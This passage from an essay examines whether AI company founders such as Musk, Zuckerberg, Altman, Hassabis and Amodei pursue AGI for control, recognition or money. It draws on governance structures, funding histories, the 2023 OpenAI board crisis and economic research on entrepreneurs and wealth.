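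The trade-off is weaker still in a fashionable industry. The median company in Wasserman's data had raised $7 million, while investors competing to put billions into AI accept terms they would refuse elsewhere. In early 2025, for example, Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. An AI founder who has kept control may therefore have given up nothing to keep it. We learn more about a founder's motives from cases in which someone offered him a lot of money to give up control, or refused to let him have it.

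### The private kingdom

In *The Theory of Economic Development*, which appeared in English in 1934, the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter considered why successful businessmen don't retire. If they worked in order to buy things, each purchase would please them less than the one before, and at some point they would stop. They would also want some free time in which to enjoy what they had bought. In his experience, they went on until their strength gave out. He suggested three other motives:

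- **The dream of a private kingdom.** Business success is the nearest a modern person can come to being a medieval lord.
- **The will to conquer.** Some people want to fight and to prove themselves superior, and they value money mainly as the score.
- **The joy of creating.** Others like getting things done and go looking for difficulties.

Schumpeter thought only the first of these motives depended on private property. People who want to win or to build could in principle do so in an organisation somebody else owns, as Hassabis has at Google.

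This was armchair psychology, and Schumpeter said that nothing in his economics depended on it. Some evidence suggests that people will accept lower incomes for independence, though. Wasserman cites research showing that self-employed people earn less on average than employees, even after allowing for income they don't report.

### Musk's robot army

In October 2025, when Tesla's shareholders were about to vote on his pay, Musk explained unusually directly why he wants control. Tesla makes humanoid robots as well as cars, and he told investors that he wasn't comfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted". He said he wanted "a strong influence" over it, and that "it's not like I'm going to go spend" the money. *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* (Fore, 2025) put his fortune at about $455 billion at the time.

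Musk's Tesla award consists of 423,743,904 restricted shares, about 12% of the company, in 12 equal batches, according to the pay consultants Meridian Compensation Partners (2025). To earn them all, he has to raise Tesla's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet operating targets that include 20 million vehicles delivered and a million robotaxis in service. A supporter quoted on Tesla's campaign page said that annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation would also have to reach $400 billion, and that Musk must produce a succession plan. He can vote each batch of shares once he has met its targets, but he can't sell any before 2033.

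ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise big shareholders on how to vote, both recommended rejecting the plan. Musk called them "corporate terrorists". Tesla replied that both firms had acknowledged how much shareholders would gain if Musk met the targets. On 6 November 2025 the plan passed with more than 75% of the votes, including Musk's own.

We can't tell from the award whether Musk wanted votes or money, because the shares provide both. He had some excuse for asking for them together. In January 2024 he said he would accept special voting shares, but lawyers had told him that a company already on the stock market couldn't create them. Because he must wait to sell the shares, the award is a better source of votes than of cash. His remark about not spending the money fits Schumpeter's view that men like him wanted it as a score.

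Musk's stated reason is that somebody responsible should have influence over the robots. He didn't ask for absolute power, which supports this explanation. He told investors that a percentage stake in the mid-20s would let shareholders dismiss him if he went "insane", and he had also named about 25% in early 2024. But Fore reports that the plan could raise his stake from 13% to nearly 29%, which is more than he said he needed. He had also sold about $39 billion of Tesla shares in 2021 and 2022, much of it to buy Twitter. Those sales reduced his influence over the company that was going to build the robots, although robots were a smaller part of Tesla then.

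In early 2024 Musk threatened to build AI and robots outside Tesla unless he got about 25% of the company's votes. This looks like a grab for power, though a man who sincerely feared robots in the wrong hands might also have preferred to build them where he had control. He already had that control at xAI, which he had founded the year before and which now belongs to SpaceX, where he has most of the votes.

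### Zuckerberg's votes

Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 60% of the votes and lets him outvote all the other shareholders combined.

In 2006, when he was 22, Mark Zuckerberg turned down Yahoo's $1 billion offer for Facebook to keep control of the company. Peter Thiel, who was on the board, recalls that Zuckerberg opened the meeting by calling it a formality, since they obviously weren't going to sell. Zuckerberg said he wouldn't know what to do with the money and would only start another social network. Someone who cared only about wealth might also have refused if he had foreseen what Facebook would be worth, but few people foresaw that.

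A later episode shows the difference between wanting money and wanting control more clearly. In December 2015 Zuckerberg promised to give away 99% of his Facebook shares during his lifetime. Doing so would eventually have ended his voting majority, so the company proposed issuing new non-voting shares, which would have let him give away almost all his wealth and stay in charge. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the idea in September 2017, days before he was due to testify. He said the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and keep control for at least 20 years without the new shares.

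So Zuckerberg was willing to part with the money but went to some trouble to keep the votes, and he has used them. Meta's virtual-reality division lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025, while many investors complained. He cut costs elsewhere when the share price collapsed in 2022, but he didn't need anyone's permission to keep funding the division, or later to spend even more on superintelligence.

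### Altman's five days

Altman had neither votes nor shares in OpenAI when the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed him on 17 November 2023. In June of that year, he had told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later gave examples, including that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

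Microsoft offered Altman and his colleagues jobs, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. They included Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier and later testified that he had considered doing so for at least a year. Five days after the dismissal, Altman had an agreement to return, and most of the directors who had opposed him were leaving.

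Voting control is a poor measure of a founder's power. Travis Kalanick of Uber and Adam Neumann of WeWork both had it, alone or with allies, and both resigned when their investors turned against them. Altman had no such control, yet the board couldn't get rid of him because the staff and Microsoft wanted him back. The staff weren't neutral judges of his character, since many of them were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company surviving.

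Altman's motives in the episode are harder to judge. To get his job back, he accepted an outside investigation and gave up his board seat, so he wasn't insisting on every kind of control. (The investigators concluded that his conduct didn't require his removal, and he rejoined the board in March 2024.) But he had been prepared to take the work to Microsoft, a company with a duty to its shareholders, although he had helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit so that AGI would belong to the world. He may have been bluffing, but if he meant it, he cared more about leading the project than about who would own the result.

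Sutskever testified that the remaining directors spent part of the same weekend discussing a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. This was similar to OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. The talks did not lead to a merger, and OpenAI's employees had shown little interest in working for anyone but Altman.

### Founders who gave control away

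When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly turned down a higher offer from Facebook. They got Google to agree to an ethics board and to keep their technology out of military use. The ethics board is said to have met once. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three founders, has described a plan for a "global interest company" with a fully independent board of trustees. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

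Hassabis asked for trustees who could overrule him, which someone bent on control would hardly have done. But the founders were also asking for more freedom from Google, which they could have wanted for reasons other than good intentions. When Google refused, Hassabis stayed. In 2023 Google merged its other main AI laboratory into DeepMind and put him in charge of the combined lab, so he probably has more influence over AGI now than if he had stayed independent. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and he co-wrote the post that explained its new principles.

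Anthropic's founders started with more bargaining power and put limits on their own control in writing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in 2023, is made up of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. Those directors can dismiss Amodei. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk has accepted anything comparable.

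The trust is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic chose the first trustees, including Paul Christiano, a former colleague of Amodei's at OpenAI, though the trustees choose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trustees have also never had to remove a popular chief executive against the wishes of his staff and investors, which OpenAI's directors tried and failed to do. Amodei has given up more formal control than most founders of his standing, but we don't know how much he would give up in a dispute.

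### Control as a means to something else

Founders have respectable reasons for wanting control. University Affairs' *The ‘Founder’s Dilemma’* objects that the choice between getting rich and keeping control leaves out most founders in science and engineering, who want to change their field. strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* notes that venture capitalists may press a company to "swing for the fences". An investor with fifty companies can afford to lose most of them on long shots. If the long shot is AGI, people who never invested could be hurt too. A founder who believes this has good reason to keep investors from running the company.

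Zuckerberg has defended his control on more ordinary grounds, saying it frees Facebook from the whims of short-term shareholders. The argument has some merit, at least for a company's first years on the stock market. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American companies that had special voting shares with similar ones that didn't. Those with special shares were worth more when they went public, but the advantage faded within about a decade, and Meta has been public since 2012.

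These reasons predict different behaviour from a plain love of power, though only in some situations:

| Situation | He wants control for its own sake | He wants to keep AGI from someone worse | He wants protection from short-term investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trustees with no shares could overrule him | He resists | He accepts if he thinks them careful and competent | He accepts |
| He could set a date on which his extra votes expire | He refuses | He agrees if someone trustworthy takes over | He agrees, if the date is distant |
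| He runs other companies that have nothing to do with AGI | He wants control there too | He doesn't much mind | He wants it wherever investors are impatient |

Fear of AGI can't explain Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta, because he had it years before he took up AGI. The need for protection from impatient investors explains part of it. But he has set no date for giving up that control, and the one independent body he has agreed to obey, Meta's Oversight Board, rules on whether particular posts should stay up.

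Musk wants control nearly everywhere, including at his car and rocket companies and his social network. He left OpenAI after failing to get control of it. He said he was willing to let Tesla's shareholders dismiss him, which counts against a simple love of power, but he was asking for their votes at the time.

The trust and DeepMind's proposed trustees are the best evidence that the founders are motivated by their mission, because a person who thinks AGI is dangerous should worry about his own judgement as well as his rivals'. But a founder can easily accept overseers who agree with him. It would be much more convincing if he obeyed a decision he opposed, even though it hurt his own interests, and didn't get it reversed. Altman is the only one of these founders whose independent board has publicly tried to remove him.

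### Wanting the credit

The desire for recognition is easier to see in Musk than in the others. He joined Tesla in early 2004 as its main investor, some months after Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning founded it. In 2006, after newspaper coverage overlooked him, he complained in an email to a Tesla executive that the portrayal of his role had been "incredibly insulting". Eberhard sued him in 2009, partly over who could claim to be a founder, and their settlement allows five people, including Musk, to use the title. In 2023, even as he condemned what OpenAI had become, Musk told CNBC that he was the reason it existed and that he had come up with its name.

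Musk's 2006 email is the best of this evidence because he wasn't writing for the public. The evidence shows that he minds when other people get the credit, which makes it harder to believe that he would be just as happy if a careful rival built AGI first. None of it shows that he builds AI to be famous.

Hassabis looks more like the scientists Merton studied, who were taught to want credit from their peers. In 2021 DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and over the following year it released free predictions for about 200 million of them. He and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024. Publishing was good for biology and also the only way to win the prize, so a wish to advance science and a wish for recognition would both have led him to publish. Commercial interests now also influence what the company publishes.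 In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months so that competitors couldn't use them.

### Measuring an inflated self

Researchers have tried to measure the self-regard of chief executives, who seldom agree to fill in personality questionnaires. In *It's all about me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick got round this by looking for traces of narcissism in public documents. They studied 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004, and recorded:

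- how prominent his photograph was in the annual report, with top marks for a picture of him alone that filled more than half a page
- how often the company's press releases named him
- how often he said "I", "me" and "my" in interviews
- how much more he earned than the next-best-paid executive, in cash and in shares

Chatterjee and Hambrick found that companies whose chief executives scored high for narcissism changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. These companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, but on average did no better or worse than the others. The AI race may seem to fit this pattern, but Chatterjee and Hambrick were careful about what they claimed and weren't sure that chief executives are more narcissistic than other people.

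In one test that supported the index, five financial analysts rated 39 of the chief executives for narcissism, and their ratings agreed closely with it (a correlation of 0.82). But the analysts may have been judging the same public behaviour that the index counts, and later tests found much weaker agreement. When 601 people played a chief executive in an online simulation, choosing their own photographs, press releases and pay, their index scores correlated only weakly (0.26) with the standard narcissism questionnaire. Among 97 German managing directors, the correlation was 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. In the simulation, scores also changed with how well the imaginary company had done, so a chief executive's photograph may reflect the company's success as much as his personality. Tests on 4,811 people found practically no link between narcissism and use of the pronoun "I".

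Cash pay can be a very misleading measure of self-importance among AI founders. OpenAI paid Altman about $76,000 in 2023 and Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1, so by this measure both would appear humbler than their colleagues.

Research that pools many studies hasn't settled how a chief executive's narcissism affects a company. *The double‐edged sword of CEO narcissism*, Priscilla Kraft's 2022 analysis of 68 studies, concludes that narcissism can improve performance by encouraging innovation. A newer analysis of 124 studies by Honsová and colleagues found no clear effect either way, according to *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from Prague University of Economics and Business. In that analysis, narcissism often had a weak or negative link with performance when chief executives rated themselves, but a small positive link when other people rated them. *Narcissism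 at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024) lists dozens of published findings, including that narcissistic chief executives commit more fraud, but also that their companies have less misconduct.

In *Narcissism and Leadership*, a 2015 analysis, Emily Grijalva and colleagues found that narcissistic people are more likely to become leaders but are no better or worse at leading. Extraversion accounted for their rise, since groups tend to choose outgoing, confident people. Founders seem to be similar. In a 2023 study of more than 21,000 start-ups, Paul McCarthy and colleagues estimated founders' personalities from their tweets and found that successful founders were more adventurous, more energetic and less modest than other people. We should therefore expect the heads of large start-ups in any industry to think well of themselves. This helps explain why such people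 end up in charge, but it doesn't explain why some of them chose to build AGI.

For individual founders, it is more informative to compare what they promised with what they did. With AlphaFold, Hassabis delivered part of what he had promised in 2010. Musk's record is more mixed. He landed and reused rockets when many experts doubted that it would ever pay, but he has long promised things years too early. In April 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Under the pay plan that shareholders approved in 2025, he has until 2035 to put a million into service.

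## Money as a motive and money as a constraint

Money can push a founder to build AGI either as a motive, because he wants to be rich, or as a constraint, because he needs investors to pay for compute and they want a return. Critics who say the race is about money often have good evidence for the constraint but present it as evidence of greed.

Altman comes closest to being a founder with no shares in his own company, so his case can help to separate money as a motive from money as a constraint. If personal wealth drives the race, he should run OpenAI less commercially than founders with billions in shares run their companies. OpenAI should behave much like those companies if the cost of compute drives the race.

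### How OpenAI came to need investors

OpenAI's founders first tried to separate the research from profit. In June 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman suggested paying researchers partly in shares of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their wealth would be "uncorrelated to what they build". He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest.

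The plan worked while research was cheap. Donors had promised $1 billion, but only about $130 million arrived. By September 2016 Altman was negotiating to get $60 million worth of compute from Microsoft in exchange for $10 million and OpenAI's advice on Microsoft's cloud products. Early in 2017 OpenAI's leaders estimated how much compute AGI might take and concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the technology journalist Brian Merchant.

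In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Later investors got lower caps. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Investors became less willing to accept the cap as the sums grew. In 2024 they invested $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion (Fortune, 2025), but they could ask for the money back if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. SoftBank, which led the next round, could cut it from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

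OpenAI met that deadline in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns. Investors got ordinary shares with no cap on returns, a change that cleared the way for a stock market listing, according to EnterpriseAM (2025). In May, Altman had told employees that caps made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not when there were many.

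| Period | Legal form | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Nonprofit | About $130 million in donations |
| 2019–2025 | Capped-profit company under the nonprofit | $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and $10 billion in 2023; $6.6 billion in 2024; up to $40 billion in 2025 |
| Since October 2025 | Public benefit corporation under the nonprofit | $122 billion in commitments in March 2026; about $11 billion more by December |

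The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board. It owns 26% of the company and Microsoft owns 27%, according to Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*. The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. The grants equaled about one four-thousandth of its wealth, though it had held the new shares for only two months. In exchange for those shares, it gave up its claim on all profits above the caps. That claim would have covered most of the profits if AGI ever earned as much as OpenAI's founders imagined.

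Altman said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company, Fortune (2025) reported. Six months later OpenAI, then worth $852 billion, filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Altman has little personal reason to take the company public, since he owns almost none of its shares and dislikes the idea of running a public company, but OpenAI has a reason to list because it needs capital.

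In September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year, reportedly to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Investors were then offering to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, and the company wanted $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By 1 December OpenAI had cut its targets to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation because too few investors were interested, and it expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). It had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*), less than a tenth of what the March round had drawn. Safety may well have been Altman's reason in September, but if private investors keep hesitating, he won't be able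 to wait long.

### What dependence on investors does

AI companies have to order compute years before they know what they will earn. OpenAI had taken on about $1.4 trillion of spending commitments by late 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Altman Waves Off Critics On OpenAI’s $1.4T Spending Commitments*. Anthropic has promised to pay $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to share-offering documents cited in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

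Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic's leases equal about 13 years of revenue. The offering eventually raised $93.5 billion, less than a quarter of the cost of the leases. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated before the listing that Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital without yet generating any free cash overall. Anthropic can therefore pay for the leases only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly. Amodei said in February 2026 that a company could go bankrupt if it bought compute for growth that came a year late.

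He can still pause a model's training, as he did in November. But customers pay for models about as good as anyone else's, so a long pause while rivals continued would threaten the revenue that pays for the leases.

The best evidence that this constraint changes what founders do is a message Amodei sent to his staff in July 2025, which *Wired* obtained. He wrote that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states because he thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He wasn't thrilled about the decision, which would probably enrich dictators, but he wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September. The message is unlikely to have been salesmanship, because Amodei was writing privately and admitting to something that fit poorly with his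 public warnings about authoritarian governments and AI.

Altman made a similar but smaller concession. In 2024 he called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI, and in early 2026 the company began testing ads in ChatGPT.

This constraint applies only to founders who insist on staying at the frontier, though. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. Investors had given it about $3 billion on those terms by the following spring. OpenAI raised forty times as much in a single round in 2026. Founders can escape most of the commercial pressure if they accept a much smaller budget and the likelihood that someone else will build AGI first. The cost of compute that founders say left them no choice is a result of their decision to compete for the lead.

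### What the founders own

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer asked Brockman why he hadn't donated most of it to the nonprofit, and confronted him with a 2017 journal entry about how to reach $1 billion. According to The Information, Musk's side contrasted this wealth with the statement in OpenAI's founding papers that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". Sutskever testified at the same trial that his stake was worth about $7 billion.

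OpenAI was a nonprofit when Brockman joined in 2015, so he could not have counted on getting shares in it. Whatever brought him there, his stake is now worth $30 billion, which gives him a financial reason to want the company to keep growing.

In October 2026 Altman still had no direct stake in OpenAI, only "this tiny, tiny sliver" through an old Y Combinator investment. He had dismissed talk of a large grant in Fortune's *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (2024), and the 2025 restructuring gave him no shares. He now thinks refusing shares was a mistake because it makes people trust him less (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He said money used to motivate him a lot, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Asked whether he did it for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true", then talked about having the most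 interesting and impactful job in the world and leaving a mark.

Chief executives rarely admit to wanting power, so Altman's answer deserves more weight than most of what he has said about himself. But it is only a partial admission, because he was choosing between two unflattering motives and quickly moved on to more attractive ones.

Altman is an imperfect test of what a founder does without shares, because he is a billionaire from other investments and some of those companies deal with OpenAI. He was a large shareholder in Reddit when it licensed its users' posts to OpenAI in 2024, and Reddit's shares jumped on the news. Still, OpenAI's growth adds far less to his fortune than Anthropic's adds to Amodei's, and OpenAI has pursued revenue at least as hard. That fits money as a constraint better than money as a founder's motive. But Brockman, the staff and the investors do own shares, and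 Altman depends on their support, which got him his job back in 2023. Their wish for money can therefore influence the company even if he doesn't share it.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion the day after trading began, and sold about $280 million of shares in the offering (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). They also receive equal pay. A pay consultant interviewed for *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) said this is unusual because chief executives normally get more than the others. Amodei, the chief executive, could presumably have asked for more.

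All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropy, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits already preparing to expand. However, Anthropic told investors that the pledges are voluntary and revocable.

Anthropic's seven founders would keep their influence even if they fulfilled the pledge. As Sataua explains, they jointly hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and each keeps a say in that vote as long as he or she retains 2% of the shares held at the listing. Zuckerberg wanted something similar for Facebook in 2015, and his shareholders sued. Unlike him, Anthropic's founders are checked by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the board. If they carry out the pledge, that will be good evidence that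 they weren't mainly after wealth, but it won't show whether they want control.

### Entrepreneurs and scientists who accept less

Economists have studied whether people who start companies give up money to do it. Barton Hamilton (2000) compared self-employed American men with employees and found that, after ten years in business, the median entrepreneur earned 35% less than he could have expected from a job. He concluded that many entrepreneurs valued being their own boss.

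Later work makes the sacrifice look smaller. Erik Hurst, Geng Li and Benjamin Pugsley (2014) estimated that self-employed people underreport their income in surveys by about a quarter. If Hamilton's men did the same, the true gap was about 13%. Gustavo Manso (2016) added that people whose businesses fail can go back to a job, so comparing earnings at one moment overstates the lifetime cost of starting one.

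Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen (2002) found that private business owners earned no more on their investment than the stock market returned, even though their households typically had more than 70% of their private business holdings in a single company. Owners taking such a risk should demand a much higher return than the market offers, perhaps 10 percentage points a year more. This puzzle has also shrunk, because private businesses did better than public shares when Katya Kartashova (2014) extended the data beyond the share boom of the 1990s.

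Most of the people in these studies ran ordinary small firms. Robert Hall and Susan Woodward (2010) studied founders with venture capital, who are more like Altman or Amodei. They made an average of $5.8 million each when they sold their companies or took them public, but almost three-quarters got nothing. For a moderately cautious person without other wealth, the gamble was worth only slightly more than zero.

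Starting a technology company is therefore a poor plan for someone who wants money and judges the odds correctly. But founders tend to be unusually confident, so some may start companies for the money because they overestimate their chances.

Scientists seem to make a clearer trade between pay and the freedom to publish. Scott Stern (2004) asked biologists about all the job offers they had received. He compared offers made to the same person, because the best scientists get both more pay and more freedom, which would make comparisons between people misleading. Employers who let their scientists publish offered about 25% less. Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach (2014) later found that some science students would want much higher pay to give up publishing, while others would want hardly any extra.

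### Rival offers in 2016 and 2025

An email that Brockman sent Musk in February 2016 allows a rough version of Stern's comparison for OpenAI. It set out what OpenAI was paying and what its rivals had offered the same people:

| Researcher | Pay elsewhere | OpenAI's terms | What he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year, a verbal offer from Facebook | $275,000 plus Y Combinator shares | Joined |
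| John Schulman | $250,000 at DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after bargaining | $275,000 plus Y Combinator shares | Joined |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 plus $600,000 in shares at Google | $275,000 plus Y Combinator shares | Joined, then returned to Google a year later |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in shares | $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000 | Stayed at Facebook |

Brockman's figures imply that the Y Combinator shares were worth about another $260,000. Zaremba therefore gave up more than half of what he could have earned, but Schulman probably got a raise. Tulloch was close to accepting and worried about the pay cut. These researchers had no shares in OpenAI, so unlike most people who join a start-up, they weren't accepting a lower salary for a chance to get rich.

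Pay at OpenAI also rose quickly. By the day after the launch, the founders had given everyone $100,000 more and asked for a personal promise to ignore counteroffers. Musk replied to an email from Brockman that they should offer more, or DeepMind would beat them. Tax filings later showed that OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016 and Goodfellow more than $800,000. A draft of OpenAI's launch announcement had said that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but the published version instead described the work as difficult.

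In 2025 Meta made far larger offers to staff its superintelligence unit. Altman claimed that the company was offering his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, which people at Meta disputed. *The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, met Zuckerberg, and then accepted about $250 million.

By 2025 Tulloch had co-founded a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he had refused a package from Meta that might have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called the description inaccurate. He joined Meta that October on terms that neither side published.

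Many others turned down Meta's offers, which their employers presented as proof of commitment to the mission. It may have been, but they also owned shares in the companies they stayed with. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at more than $1 trillion in November 2026. Each share rose by less than that because the company issued new ones, but many Anthropic employees have probably made more by staying than they would have made at Meta.

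### Whether a billionaire can want more money

People sometimes argue that money can't motivate men as rich as Musk because they already have more than they could ever spend. Whether this is true depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to a person as they get richer.

Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, because ln(2W) − ln(W) = ln 2 for any W. Going from $300 billion to $600 billion is worth as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. An extra dollar adds six million times less satisfaction for someone with $300 billion than for someone with $50,000, but the richer person has opportunities to gain billions.

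Now suppose satisfaction is −1/W, where W is again wealth. This is what Hall and Woodward meant by a moderately cautious person. Doubling wealth adds 1/(2W), so doubling $300 billion adds one six-millionth as much satisfaction as doubling $50,000. Under this formula, all the money in the world would please the billionaire less than finding a penny would please the person with $50,000.

The evidence falls between the logarithm and −1/W, but closer to the logarithm. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell (2008) measured how reported happiness changes with income in several large surveys. On a scale where the logarithm is 1 and −1/W is 2, they got about 1.26. If that held for wealth at any level, doubling $300 billion would be worth about 1/58 as much as doubling $50,000, a weak but not negligible motive. However, few if any billionaires answer such surveys, so this figure extrapolates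 far beyond the data.

In a study of more than 4,000 millionaires, Grant Donnelly and colleagues (2018) asked participants how much wealth they would need to be perfectly happy. Only 13% said they already had enough, and about half wanted at least five times as much.

These formulas also ignore how much other people have. In a 1998 survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway found that about half their respondents would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. A billionaire who cares about rank can want more as long as anyone is richer, and he would probably dislike giving his fortune away.

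The Anthropic pledge is therefore some evidence against rank as a motive. The size of the sacrifice depends on how utility varies with wealth (W). If utility is logarithmic, falling from $20 billion to $4 billion hurts as much as falling from $50,000 to $10,000. If utility is −1/W, the fall from $20 billion to $4 billion hardly hurts at all, and a founder might make the pledge just to be well thought of.

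Money also has uses beyond consumption. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political group supporting Donald Trump, whose government was deciding how to regulate AI. Someone with a goal that costs trillions, such as building a city on Mars, may value his 300th billion dollars as much as his first.

Most private fortunes are too small to pay for AGI, though. Amodei's $20 billion would cover less than 5% of Anthropic's leases. A founder who wanted money only to build AGI should therefore care much more about what his company can raise than about what he owns. Altman has behaved that way, and so will the Anthropic founders if they keep their pledge. Musk is the exception because his own fortune is large enough to matter.

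### AGI as a way to raise money

Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of AGI is a fundraising tool. In 2019 Altman told an audience of investors and entrepreneurs that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it would. He said that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn a return for investors. People laughed, and he said he meant it. In Merchant's view, this promise took the place of a business model, and investors tolerated that because low interest rates had got them used to backing grand, unprofitable companies.

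He supports this with a timeline. OpenAI made AGI central in its Charter in April 2018, shortly after Musk left and while it was looking for new funders. It put the term in the headline when it announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. In May 2024, during a run of scandals, it announced that it was training a new model on the "path to AGI".

Microsoft's $10 billion commitment in January 2023 is an exception in the timeline. It was the largest sum OpenAI had yet received, but the announcement didn't mention AGI. Merchant suggests that ChatGPT was popular enough by then that OpenAI didn't need the term. He may be right, but if using the term and omitting it both count as marketing, no announcement could be evidence against his view.

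Merchant goes further and suggests that Musk and Altman founded OpenAI largely to hold back Google. The private emails partly support this. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least "for recruitment purposes". So the founders chose some of their public ideals partly for their effect on an audience. But Musk used the same language about danger in private as in public, and told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". If he had feared only for his market share, he would have had no reason to disguise that from a colleague.

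Legg, Hassabis and others talked about AGI years before it attracted much money, so they didn't invent the idea to raise funds. Merchant's argument doesn't depend on their having done so. He grants that many of the founders clearly believe in the risks, but says this makes no difference to how the story works. Investors may have chosen the believers whose ideas promised the largest returns. The industry would then consist mostly of sincere people, but money would still explain why they became prominent.

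AGI talk did not fade once the companies had plenty of customers, as it should have if it were mainly a substitute for revenue. Altman said in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", but by then he and his rivals were talking about superintelligence instead. Merchant could answer that OpenAI still needs a story much bigger than its sales because it has promised to spend $1.4 trillion.

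## OpenAI's 2017 negotiation as a test of the three explanations

In the summer and autumn of 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever tried to agree on who would own and run the company they hoped would build AGI. Nobody could have everything he wanted, so each had to decide what he cared about most. They did much of their arguing in writing.

After Musk sued in 2024, OpenAI published emails that mostly embarrassed him, and his lawyers later quoted damaging passages from Brockman's private journal. The documents are still unusually good evidence, because the people writing them in 2017 had little reason to expect strangers to read them.

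### Why the founders wanted a company

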